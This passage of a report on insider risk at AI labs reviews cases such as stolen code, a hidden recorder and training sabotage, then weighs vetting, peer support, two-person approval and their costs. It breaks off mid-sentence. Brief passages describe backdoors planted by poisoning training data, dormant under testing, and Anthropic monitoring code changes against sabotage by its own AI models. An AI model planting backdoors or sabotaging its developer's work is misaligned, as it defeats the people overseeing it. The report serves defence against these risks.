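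xAI found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The company says he then admitted it in writing with his lawyer present. If the allegations are true, the log review worked but came 17 days too late to stop anything. xAI also says that it runs background checks on employees who may access its data. A check for debt would have been useless on a man who had just received $7 million, and his new wealth had an obvious explanation.

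xAI sued OpenAI as well, alleging that it had hired at least eight xAI employees to get at confidential information. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the suit singled out this engineer and one other as targets because of their access to code. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to reveal secrets or knew that he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether he took anything.

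The judge also treated OpenAI's questions about his past projects as a routine part of hiring. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes her as writing that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work. Engineers who change jobs inevitably take some knowledge with them that logs do not record.

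X Corp., formerly Twitter, made a similar accusation in a December 2025 lawsuit against a former head of infrastructure optimization, whom it had fired after she criticized its owner, Elon Musk, on social media. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reports the allegation that she downloaded 6 million lines of source code to USB drives and used the code to start her own company. Her criticism of Musk would have been a poor reason to suspect her of theft, since many employees criticize their bosses without stealing anything.

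### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI security team searching an executive conference room for listening devices found one plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the allegations summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), he joined the company in July 2025 and installed the recorder about 14 months later.

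The complaint describes several warning signs from the preceding weeks. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. He also asked a workplace tool where executives held their meetings. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) adds that from 24 September he allegedly used his spouse's account to ask a chatbot how to build, install and encrypt audio recorders. OpenAI could have seen the first two signs but probably not the third.

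On 5 October, five days after the sweep, a newly installed camera allegedly filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television. OpenAI was timing its actions to suit the FBI's investigation, and says it cut off his network access and restricted his movements before firing him. It is unclear whether those restrictions were in place when he entered the room on 5 October. Forlini considers the return to the room a breakdown in security.

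Neither OpenAI nor the FBI has reported evidence that any recordings left the company, and OpenAI says it has no sign that he took model weights or source code. The complaint does not say why he wanted the recordings. Arguing against his release before trial, prosecutors said he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", his home country, and the court ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. He is not charged with spying for Saudi Arabia. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to Kolinichenko (2026), in *CNBC*, a Russian report relaying the American broadcaster's coverage.

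### Sabotage at ByteDance and xAI

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had fired an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It denied rumors that he had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and cost it tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese press reports attributed the sabotage to his anger over how the company allocated computing power. If those reports are right, he would be the clearest example of an employee acting from grievance, but the sabotage accusation comes from the company that sued him.

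In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process, but did not say who made it or why. Because the person has not been publicly identified, the incident provides little evidence about screening. It shows that one employee could alter what a public AI system told its users without a second person's approval.

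### Impostors and recruits

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The impostor had passed four video interviews and a background check by using a real American's identity and a doctored photograph. As soon as the work laptop arrived, the impostor began loading malware onto it, and KnowBe4's security software raised an alert. The company said it lost no data.

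North Korea has placed many such workers. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said they had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies, often with the help of accomplices who kept the company laptops in American homes. One worker allegedly accessed export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Most seem to be after wages, which support the North Korean government, but a worker with a login can also steal files.

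Twitter's case followed the more usual pattern, in which a state recruits someone already in the job. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former employees and a Saudi national, accusing the employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). In August 2022 a jury convicted one of the employees, a US citizen named Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and of other crimes. The charges against him included giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*). He had worked at Twitter for about a year before he met that official.

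### What might have caught them earlier

The last column of the table is a judgment based on public information. Except for Google and Twitter, the entries rest on accusations or an employer's account. "Technical log" includes controls that block an action as well as records of it.

| Case | Kind of insider | Time from hiring to act | Signs before hiring | Signs during employment | How it was discovered | What might have caught it earlier |
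|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Thief | 3 years | None public | Months in China, a second job, a colleague scanning his badge | An upload alert, then news of his investor pitch | Technical log; financial or foreign-ties check; colleague report |
| xAI | Alleged thief | 17 months | None public | Sold shares, accepted a rival's offer | Routine log review | Technical log |
| X Corp. | Alleged thief, perhaps with a grievance | Unclear | None public | Criticized the owner | Unclear | Technical log |
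| OpenAI | Unknown | 14 months | None public | Hung around a room he could not use, asked about executives' meetings | Sweep for listening devices | Technical log; colleague report |
| ByteDance | Alleged saboteur, reportedly with a grievance | Unclear | None public | Reported anger over computing power | Unclear | Technical log; perhaps a support program |
| KnowBe4 | Impostor working for a state | Immediate | Stolen identity, doctored photograph | Malware on the new laptop | Security software alert | Identity check |
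| Twitter | Spy recruited on the job | About a year | None public | Saudi payments, looking up users without a work reason | Unclear | Technical log; financial or foreign-ties check |

Technical logs or controls might have helped in six of the seven cases. Checks on finances or foreign ties might have helped in two, colleague reports in two, an identity check in one, and a support program in perhaps one. KnowBe4's software caught the impostor, but a stricter identity check could have prevented the hire.

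Logs produce false alarms too. Suppose 100 of the example lab's 2,000 staff upload something from work to a personal account each year, and one of them is a thief. An alert would be right only 1 percent of the time, no better than a psychological test. But an investigator can open the files and see whether they are holiday photographs or chip designs, whereas nobody can check a worrying personality score this way. Google's investigator had asked Ding about his files, and checking his upload history would have answered the question.

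A check on foreign ties would have to look at conduct instead of nationality. The engineers in the Google, xAI and OpenAI cases are all foreign nationals. But if 800 of the example lab's staff were too, including both of its dangerous employees, the other 798 would still be harmless. Ding's undisclosed second job was much rarer than his nationality and a stronger warning sign. Google could have looked for it by asking staff to declare outside work and occasionally checking company registers and investor events.

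Colleagues might have made a difference at Google in particular. The employee who scanned Ding's badge knew that Ding was traveling and wanted to appear to be in the office. The employee may have thought this was a harmless favor. A clear rule that badge sharing is always a security matter could have prompted them to report the request, or at least refuse it.

### What the cases suggest about psychological testing

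No public record suggests that any of these seven people had a mental illness or a crisis like the one that preceded the Germanwings crash. In four of the five cases where the timing is known, the person had worked for the company for about a year or more before the alleged act, so a test at hiring would have had to predict a decision the person had probably not yet made. The fifth was the North Korean impostor, who intended to deceive KnowBe4 from the start and misled four interviewers before being hired.

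This is weaker evidence against testing than it looks. Prosecutors and employers have little reason to publish a defendant's medical history, and someone who steals may also be in distress. Seven cases is also a small sample. If one insider in five were in a mental health crisis, a random sample of seven would include no one in crisis about 21 percent of the time.

The way these cases surfaced also favors logs, because employers who read logs and sweep rooms find the insiders those methods can reveal. There is no public evidence that any of these companies gave staff psychological tests designed to find insiders, so the cases don't show whether such tests work. The better argument against relying on them is still that they would flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. The cases do show that the behavior that exposed these insiders, or could have, mostly involved files, rooms and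 outside employers.

### The cases nobody hears about

Companies choose which cases become public. Two of the seven come from lawsuits by Musk's companies, which may reflect his willingness to sue more than his employees' conduct. Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second among priorities for AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. Shared records would let labs compare many more insiders than appear in the press, including those whom employers stopped before they did harm.

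The public cases probably also overrepresent clumsy insiders. Ding pitched his company to investors under his own name, and the OpenAI engineer allegedly left a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identification. A trained spy would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Sabotage is the hardest type of insider case to count. ByteDance knew that someone had disrupted its training, and Grok's users could see that something was wrong, but a careful saboteur would avoid obvious damage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden backdoors stay dormant during normal testing and that searching a model's weights for them works much less well on large models. It also reports that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, from misleading patterns in their training data. A lab that found such a flaw might therefore be unable to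 tell whether an employee had put it there.

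## Personnel measures an AI lab could adopt

Frontier labs have begun to hire investigators, close off parts of their buildings and divide up access to their research. Their public statements describe these controls in much more detail than how they vet or support their staff.

### What labs say they do now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that 11 developers' policies include measures to secure model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls around its weights. Anyone who wants access to the weights needs a second person's authorization, and work computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems and has a set procedure for changing those systems. It designed these controls mainly to stop non-state attackers. Its policy at the time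 covered basic insider risk but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders."

OpenAI combines access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring with "insider-risk programs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched* (Gülen, 2025) describes OpenAI's policy of "information tenting", which restricts a sensitive project to designated staff. OpenAI used this policy while developing its o1 model.

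Former employees describe much looser practice. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. One source said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

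*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation into how the labs guard against spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles in its offices. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and says it has strict vetting and insider-risk monitoring.

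Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to expand their insider-risk teams. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites counts by the data company Revelio Labs, which found that Anthropic advertised 33 jobs related to insider risk in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI advertised 22, up from nine. OpenAI wants its senior investigators to have eight years' experience and a US security clearance. These investigators look for threats in logs and access records, interview staff, and work with the legal and personnel departments. The counts don't show how many people were hired, and a former Secret Service agent said that both labs were struggling to fill the posts.

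### What security researchers recommend

In the 2026 agenda for AI security, experts ranked vetting adapted from government practice tenth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues suggest that labs create their own clearance tiers, matched to the sensitivity of what each person can access. Labs would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly. Software would limit even cleared staff to what their work required. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and deter talented applicants.

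RAND's advice starts with reducing the number of people who can access the weights, which also reduces the number a lab has to vet. But only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialized in insider threats, and Martin and Mercer note that many established practices in personnel security have little empirical basis. None of the six measures below has been trialed at an AI lab, so the case for each rests on evidence from elsewhere.

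### Identity and background checks

A lab can meet every recruit in person, examine original documents, and call former employers on phone numbers it has found itself. It should do this before it sends out a laptop. The North Korean impostor at KnowBe4 might well have failed these checks. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try.

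Background checks are meant to reveal reasons to distrust someone whose identity is genuine. Gekker and colleagues point out that commercial checks usually cover only criminal records and past jobs. Government investigators also examine finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and sometimes mental health treatment, and an applicant who lies to them may be committing a crime. The government could extend security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. It could also offer labs parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

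The Google engineer had worked at the company for three years before he began copying files, so even a thorough investigation at hiring might have found nothing. Gekker and colleagues cite his case as a reason for deeper vetting, but it is a better argument for checking employees again later.

The evidence for identity checks is fairly good, because an employer can verify who an applicant is. Background checks may also stop a few thieves with a record of fraud and occasionally expose a spy who has already sided with another country. They are most likely to fail when an intelligence service sends someone with a genuine name, a real degree and no police record. They also reveal almost nothing about employees who will turn against the lab, or fall ill, years later.

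### Repeated checks for the 200 staff with the most access

Once a year, the example lab could ask each of the 200 people who can access model weights or change training code to declare outside jobs, company directorships, large debts and approaches from foreign officials. It would compare the answers with company registers, court records and, where the law allows, credit reports. It would run an extra check when someone was promoted or moved to a more sensitive project.

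Suppose the review finds something unexplained for ten of the 200 employees, or 5 percent. One investigator could discuss each case with the employee and check the explanation against documents. Nearly all ten would be innocent, but an undeclared directorship is much easier to resolve than a worrying personality score.

These checks could detect thieves who have set up a company, spies who have started receiving money, and people whose debts make them easy to recruit or coerce. They could also reveal recruitment attempts. AsiaOne reports that the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI was regularly in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new Saudi AI company. If OpenAI had required staff in his position to declare such approaches, he would have had to report the contact or lie about it. A lie would have given the company grounds to act, but only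 if it learned of the contact another way.

The evidence for disclosure forms and continuous vetting is moderate. Known spies have often had money trouble or undeclared foreign ties, but so have many loyal people. No agency has published how many spies its continuous vetting has caught. A careful spy would also lie on the disclosure form and keep any payments in a foreign account.

Checks are most likely to fail because nobody follows up on what they find. The CIA, for example, was slow to ask how Aldrich Ames had paid for his house. Huxiu reports that security teams at these companies have no veto over executives, so a lab's board could hire an outside firm to check the executives and report to the board.

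### Psychological assessment

In an airline-style assessment, a psychologist would interview recruits for the 200 most sensitive jobs, perhaps with a questionnaire, and tell the lab only whether the result was satisfactory. The assessment could reach employees already in a crisis and willing to talk about it. It could miss spies, thieves and people acting from conviction, who may be in excellent mental health.

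Assessment at entry has the weakest evidence of the six measures as a way of finding insiders. Nobody has shown that it predicts deliberate harm, and the example lab's hypothetical test, which is better than most real ones, would wrongly flag about ten of the 200. The most likely failure is that staff learn to hide their problems from both doctors and the lab. Huxiu reports that some security advisers recommend examining candidates' social lives and finances, and even using polygraphs, which can also raise false alarms.

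A psychological assessment after a specific event is easier to defend than routine screening. A lab could ask for one when someone in a sensitive job has threatened violence or is returning from a long absence for severe mental illness. The psychologist would examine one person for a stated reason, and could recommend treatment or temporary limits on access. The lab should use an outside psychologist and let the employee seek a second opinion. Otherwise, managers may be tempted to send their critics for assessment.

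### Confidential peer support, separate from security

A support program would work much like those for pilots, in which trained colleagues take calls, a psychologist advises them, and most cases go no further. It could reach employees in crisis, some people with debts or grievances, and people under threat who want a way out. Surveys of European pilots suggest that most would call such a program, but that those with symptoms of depression are less willing. No study has shown that peer support prevents deliberate harm.

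An AI lab would have to work harder than an airline to convince staff that the program is confidential. An employee with a gambling problem will wonder who reads the counselor's notes when the company employs former intelligence officers to watch its staff. An independent provider should run the program and keep the records on its own systems, and its contract should forbid the lab to ask who has called. The lab would receive only yearly totals. Peers would tell callers not to discuss technical details of their work, to keep secrets from leaking through the program.

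The provider also needs a short written list of reasons for breaking confidentiality, which every employee should see before calling. Three would probably be enough:

- Someone's life is in serious and immediate danger.
- The caller has begun to steal from the lab or sabotage its models, or has a definite plan to do so, whether willingly or under threat.
- The law requires disclosure.

The list leaves out debt, drinking, depression, affairs, relatives abroad, job offers from rivals and criticism of the lab. Adding them would give the security team more information about each caller, but fewer people would call, probably starting with those who have the most to hide.

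With the caller's consent, the support provider would ask one named security officer to temporarily suspend the caller's access to weights and training code, without telling the officer why. The suspension has to cover passwords, badges and open sessions. The caller has to keep full pay, including bonuses and share awards, which can be worth more than salary at an AI lab. After a fixed period, perhaps three months, an outside doctor or another suitable expert would advise on whether the caller could return.

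Colleagues may still guess why someone has lost access. The lab could make this harder by suspending access whenever anyone goes on holiday, takes parental leave or changes project, so that suspensions become routine.

Suppose officials in another country visit a researcher's brother and ask about her work. She is frightened and calls the program. The psychologist explains that the lab can suspend her access that day and keep paying her. If the officials then ask for files, she can truthfully say she can't get them. She agrees to let the psychologist tell the security officer, who puts her in touch with the FBI. If she refused, the psychologist would keep her secret unless she said she was about to copy the files to protect her brother.

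The most likely cause of the program's failure would be a breach of trust. If one manager used something an employee had told a peer, other employees would hear of it and stop calling. The lab might not notice, because calls could also fall if staff had fewer problems.

### Reports from colleagues and managers

Staff are more likely to report a colleague if they know which behavior to report. The example lab could publish a list of perhaps six behaviors: lending a badge, seeking files or rooms unrelated to one's job, evading a security control, hiding an outside employer, concealing an approach from a foreign government, and threatening sabotage or violence. Reports would go to the insider risk team, which would check the logs before questioning anyone. Reports about executives or the risk team would go to a board member.

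This measure can reach all five kinds of insider if they do something visible. The evidence for it is mixed. Colleagues saw warning signs in both Jack Teixeira and the Google engineer, but the people who knew enough didn't tell security staff in time in either case. A list might have helped at Google, but Teixeira's superiors also needed a penalty for staying silent.

The most likely failure is that employees don't report their concerns, and leaders can encourage that silence by ignoring the concerns they do hear. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI staff warned top managers and the board about weak security for years, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working. Employees who think nobody acted on their last warning have little reason to risk a friendship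 by reporting a colleague. The lab should tell employees what it did with each report they make, as far as privacy allows.

Some reports may also be malicious or prejudiced. Limiting reports to a list of specific actions reduces this risk because it excludes accents, nationalities, political opinions and odd personalities. Investigators can then check facts, such as whether someone entered a room, instead of claims that someone "seems disloyal", which they have no fair way to check.

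### Departures and grievances

The Google engineer downloaded stolen files less than two weeks before resigning, and the xAI engineer allegedly copied files three days before resigning. Cutting off access when someone resigns would have been too late to prevent either act. It would still prevent further copying, but the lab also needs to review what the person copied before resigning.

When one of the 200 resigns, the example lab could end their access to weights the same day, keep only the other access needed for the handover, and review their past three months of downloads and uploads. If 10 percent of them left each year, the lab would do 20 reviews a year. A review on the day the xAI engineer resigned could have found the alleged copying two weeks sooner. When a lab dismisses someone, it should cut off their access before telling them.

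The lab should also ask departing employees to confirm in writing that they have returned everything, and tell them what they may use in their next job. This could deter theft and prevent some honest mistakes. It would do little about spies, because they have strong reasons to stay at the lab.

Labs need to address grievances long before anyone resigns. An employee who believes a manager has stolen credit or unfairly withheld computing power could complain to someone outside the team and get a written answer within, say, 30 days. An employee who believes the lab's work is dangerous needs a way to reach the board and clear information about which outside bodies they can legally approach. A legal way to object might keep some people from leaking or sabotaging, but others would decide it was useless and act anyway.

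Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who break real confidentiality rules. But if its staff believe that it punishes criticism, they will distrust its reporting channel and support program too. An outside review of such dismissals could help, especially when the dismissed person has criticized the lab.

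The evidence for departure checks is moderately strong, since theft shortly before a resignation is a familiar pattern and logs can reveal it. But the evidence that fair grievance hearings prevent sabotage is much weaker, because nobody can count the acts that didn't happen. Departure checks are most likely to fail when the thief copied the files earlier or used a method that the logs don't cover.

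### The two-person cockpit rule

All six measures are meant to influence or identify people. A lab can also limit what any one person can do alone. Such limits are hard to evaluate, as Europe's changing advice on leaving a pilot alone in the cockpit shows.

EASA published *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) on 27 March, three days after the Germanwings crash. It recommended, as a temporary measure, that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant would usually step in when one pilot left. That July, the agency's task force advised keeping the recommendation and evaluating it after a year, according to EASA's *Action plan for the implementation of the Germanwings Task Force recommendations* (2015).

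Pilots disliked the minimum-occupancy measure. The European Cockpit Association's position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) objected that regulators had acted after an extremely rare event without properly assessing threats and risks. EASA surveyed airlines, authorities, unions and the public between January and March 2016 and received 3,784 replies. Because 86 percent of the replies came from individual pilots, EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) also gives results for a more balanced group of 268 respondents. Of these, 165 did not think the measure was effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion.

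The new risk respondents mentioned most often was harm to security. The rule brings another person into the cockpit, who could also be dangerous. They also mentioned distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The alternatives they named most often were better medical and psychological examinations and peer support.

In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice to keep two people in the cockpit and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, called the new guidance "kind of loose". Airlines were to consider support programs and the psychological and security screening of their crews, according to AirlineGeeks' *EASA Releases New Advisory On Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*. In effect, EASA let airlines rely on these measures instead of a second person. SWISS, part of the Lufthansa Group, was among the airlines that then dropped the two-person rule,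 as 50SkyShades' *SWISS two-persons-in-the-cockpit rule to be abolished* reports.

On 18 May 2026 EASA reversed course, and its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends two people in the cockpit at all times. The main reason is now sudden illness rather than suicide. On a Lufthansa flight in 2024, for example, a pilot became incapacitated while alone in the cockpit. EASA judged that the rule had not created risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out. It pointed to countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, and to European airlines that had kept the rule voluntarily. It gave no accident figures, so the reversal rests on operating experience and judgment, as the earlier relaxation rested largely on opinion. The advice is still not mandatory, and an airline can do without the second person if it documents an equally safe alternative.

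### Requiring a second person at a lab

Two-person approval at a lab would apply to spies, thieves and employees in crisis alike, so nobody would have to tell them apart. A second person in the cockpit similarly helps whether the pilot is suicidal, psychotic or unconscious. With two-person approval, the lab would not have to accuse anyone, and it would avoid the false alarms of screening because it would not be trying to predict who is dangerous.

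How much the second person needs to know depends on the task. Under EASA's advice, a flight attendant with a year's experience can be the second person in the cockpit. The attendant sits away from the controls, works the door, watches for interference and raises the alarm if the pilot collapses. Approving access to model weights is similarly simple, because the approver mainly has to check who wants the weights, why, and where they will go. Approving a change to training code or data requires an expert who understands what the change will do.

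The lab should add approvers without giving more people access, or it would create the security problem that pilots complained of. The example lab could choose approvers from the existing 200 and show them the request but not the weights. Software should assign the approver at random. If one approver in ten agrees to anything, an insider who can choose will go to one of those and succeed every time, while an insider with a randomly assigned approver would succeed 10 percent of the time. An insider who made seven requests would still have a better than even chance of getting one approved, so the lab should investigate refusals instead of letting people try again.

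Software also has to enforce the two-person rule. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process to change Grok's instructions. EASA accepts exceptions for airlines with good alternatives, and emergencies will sometimes justify one at a lab, but an override should alert several people at once and lead to a review the next day. Administrators of the approval system also need a second person's approval, since they could otherwise switch it off.

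Limits on outgoing data would support an approval requirement. If frontier weights take up two terabytes and nobody can send out more than ten gigabytes a day, one person would need 200 days to copy them out. An insider might get around the limit, but would also have to get past the approver.

Subtle sabotage is harder to stop. *AI Integrity* cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. If an insider hid 250 malicious documents among 10 million, a reviewer who read a random 1,000 would have about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any of them. Reviewers would do better to check where a batch of data came from and who changed it, using records that the person making the change can't edit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists monitoring of proposed code changes among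 the company's safeguards against sabotage by its own AI models. The same monitoring might detect sabotage by people.

For protecting model weights, limits on what one employee can do alone should take priority over the six personnel measures. These limits still fail if two insiders cooperate, or if a colleague approves a request as a favor, much as someone scanned Ding's badge for him. They also don't protect research methods that an employee can describe from memory. Vetting, reporting and fair treatment matter most for those secrets.

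The table gives a judgment of how likely each measure is to prevent an insider's act or reveal it in time, assuming the lab implements the measure well. The last two rows cover limits on what one person can do alone.

| Measure | Spy | Thief | Grievance or conviction | Coerced employee | Employee in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and background checks | Possible if planted; unlikely if recruited later | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
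| Repeated checks | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Psychological assessment | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Confidential peer support | Unlikely | Unlikely, except by easing debts early | Possible for grievance; unlikely for conviction | Possible | Possible |
| Colleague and manager reports | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
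| Care over departures and grievances | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Two-person approval and data limits, against weight theft | Likely, unless there is an accomplice | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Two-person approval, against subtle sabotage | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

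## What these measures would cost in money, staff and open dissent

The personnel measures would cost the example lab roughly $2.5 million to $15 million a year, less than 1 percent of what it would spend to employ the 2,000 staff they cover. Slower hiring and staff who stop voicing safety concerns could harm the lab more than the expense would. Employment law rules out some of the checks that security advisers recommend.

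### A yearly budget for the example lab

The best public data on vetting prices comes from DCSA (2025), the defense agency that runs continuous vetting for the US government. Since October 2026, it has charged civilian agencies $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, used for top secret clearances, and $455 for a Tier 3, used for secret clearances. Labor probably accounts for most of the difference. Bought separately, an in-depth interview with the applicant costs $1,139 and an interview with one acquaintance costs $424, while a credit check costs $12.

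Continuous government vetting costs $83.40 per person a year, or $417 over five years, compared with $3,230 for one Tier 5 reinvestigation. Private labs can't buy these services, and commercial firms can't search the government's own files, so these prices only indicate what similar work might cost.

EASA estimated in 2016 that an airline would spend €48,000 setting up its psychological tests and €17,500 assessing 100 new pilots. The €175 per pilot probably doesn't cover a long interview with a psychologist.

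The budget is based on these assumptions: the lab hires 400 people a year into jobs with sensitive access, including 40 into the 200 most sensitive jobs; employing one person, including shares, costs $500,000 a year in the low version and $1 million in the high one; and a euro is worth $1.15.

| Item | Low version | Cost | High version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background investigations | Tier 5 price for 40 recruits, Tier 3 for 360 | $399,000 | Tier 5 price for all 400 | $2,356,000 |
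| Continuous vetting | 200 staff | $17,000 | 2,000 staff | $167,000 |
| Psychological evaluations | EASA's prices, 40 recruits | $63,000 | $1,500 interview for all 400 recruits | $600,000 |
| Peer support service | Small outside provider; 10 peers train for three days | $200,000 | Larger provider; 20 peers train for four days | $800,000 |
| Full pay during suspended access | 4 people for three months | $500,000 | 10 people for three months | $2,500,000 |
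| Insider risk team | 4 people at $300,000 | $1,200,000 | 15 people at $500,000 | $7,500,000 |
| Staff time lost to false alarms | 110 alerts; 2 recruits delayed | $150,000 | 200 alerts; 20 recruits delayed | $1,200,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2.5 million** | | **$15.1 million** |

The last item assumes that an employee takes four hours to answer an alert, and that 5 percent of harmless recruits fail the psychological evaluation and start work two weeks late while a specialist sees them.

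The peer support service would be fairly small. British Safety Council's *Clearer skies ahead* quotes an estimate that 3 to 4 percent of pilots approach such a program, and the same rate at the example lab would mean 60 to 80 people. Making it safe for them to call would cost more. EPPSI expects loss-of-license protection to be costly for an airline that doesn't already insure against it, and the lab's equivalent is full pay for people who have given up their access. Pilots' unions finance many of the American programs, but most AI researchers have no union to do the same, so the lab would have to pay.

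About half of either total pays for the insider risk team. A lab that tried to save money by buying only continuous vetting, for $17,000, would have nobody to investigate the alerts. The CIA had a similar problem with Aldrich Ames, when it learned of his expensive house but was slow to investigate how he had paid for it.

Two-person approval is not in the table because it restricts access instead of assessing people. If staff made 10,000 requests a year and each took an approver ten minutes, the approvals would cost between $420,000 and $830,000 a year in working time. Expert review of changes to training code would add to this cost, though most developers already review code for other reasons.

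### Whether peer support pays for itself

Advocates of peer support often say it saves more money than it costs. Droog, speaking for EPPSI, told small helicopter operators in 2025 that every euro spent returns four, through careers saved, fewer long absences and less unplanned training. He credited the figure to Stiftung Mayday. His slides also describe the evidence for peer support's effectiveness as scarce. Bekker (2020), in *9H-PAN Pilot Peer Support*, gave the same ratio, counting savings on long-term sickness, training and recruitment. Bekker co-founded a company that provides these programs to airlines.

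The International Transport Workers' Federation puts the return at 300 to 400 percent, from lower absenteeism, staff turnover and medical expenses. It says indirect benefits such as morale could raise this to 2,500 percent. It cites no study for either figure. Getting back four euros for every euro spent is a profit of three euros, or a 300 percent return, so the federation may be restating the same estimate.

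EASA's 2016 proposal for the European rules contains the most detailed calculation of costs and savings, which Stiftung Mayday had presented at a conference that June. In that calculation, a program costs €482,500 for fixed expenses, training and supervision. It saves €846,000 by reducing short-term sick leave and €1.8 million by reducing long-term leave, or about €5.50 for every euro spent. The calculation doesn't include any savings from preventing accidents or crimes.

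These figures are hard to check. The table doesn't give the period, the number of pilots or the method for estimating how much leave pilots would otherwise have taken. It also puts the cost at less than one euro per pilot per month. At that price, €482,500 would cover more than 40,000 pilots for a year, about as many as work in all of Europe, so the costs may span several years. EASA printed the sums under a heading about unannounced drug and alcohol testing, although none of the listed costs is for tests. Still, the program would have recovered its costs if only 18 percent of the claimed savings were real.

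Estimated returns on other workplace programs vary widely. *Economic Evaluation of Proactive PTSI Mitigation Programs for Public Safety Personnel*, a review of programs to prevent post-traumatic stress injuries among emergency and health workers, found returns ranging from a loss of 20 percent to a gain of 3,560 percent. A German peer support program saved the most, at €6,672 per participant. If each of 70 callers saved the example lab that much, the total of about $540,000 would cover the low-cost service but not the paid leave as well.

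Some programs lose money. *Effectiveness and Cost-benefit Evaluation of a Comprehensive Workers’ Health Surveillance Program* followed meat processing workers whose employer offered health checks to keep them fit for work. After the program began, absence cost the employer an average of €775 more per participant, and the total loss was €975 each including the cost of the program. This was not peer support, but a support program at a lab could also increase absence at first, since it would encourage people to take time off.

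An airline saves money quickly when a pilot returns to work, because it can't legally fly without pilots and has to retrain those who have been away. A missing researcher delays a project, which is harder to price. Stiftung Mayday can also spread its fixed costs over many airlines, so a lab would do better to estimate its own savings. If replacing an employee costs half a year's pay, or $250,000, the low-cost version of the service and the paid leave would together pay for themselves if they prevented three resignations a year. Any reduction in theft or sabotage would be an additional benefit.

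### When a measure breaks even

For security, a measure pays if it costs less than the amount by which it reduces the expected loss:

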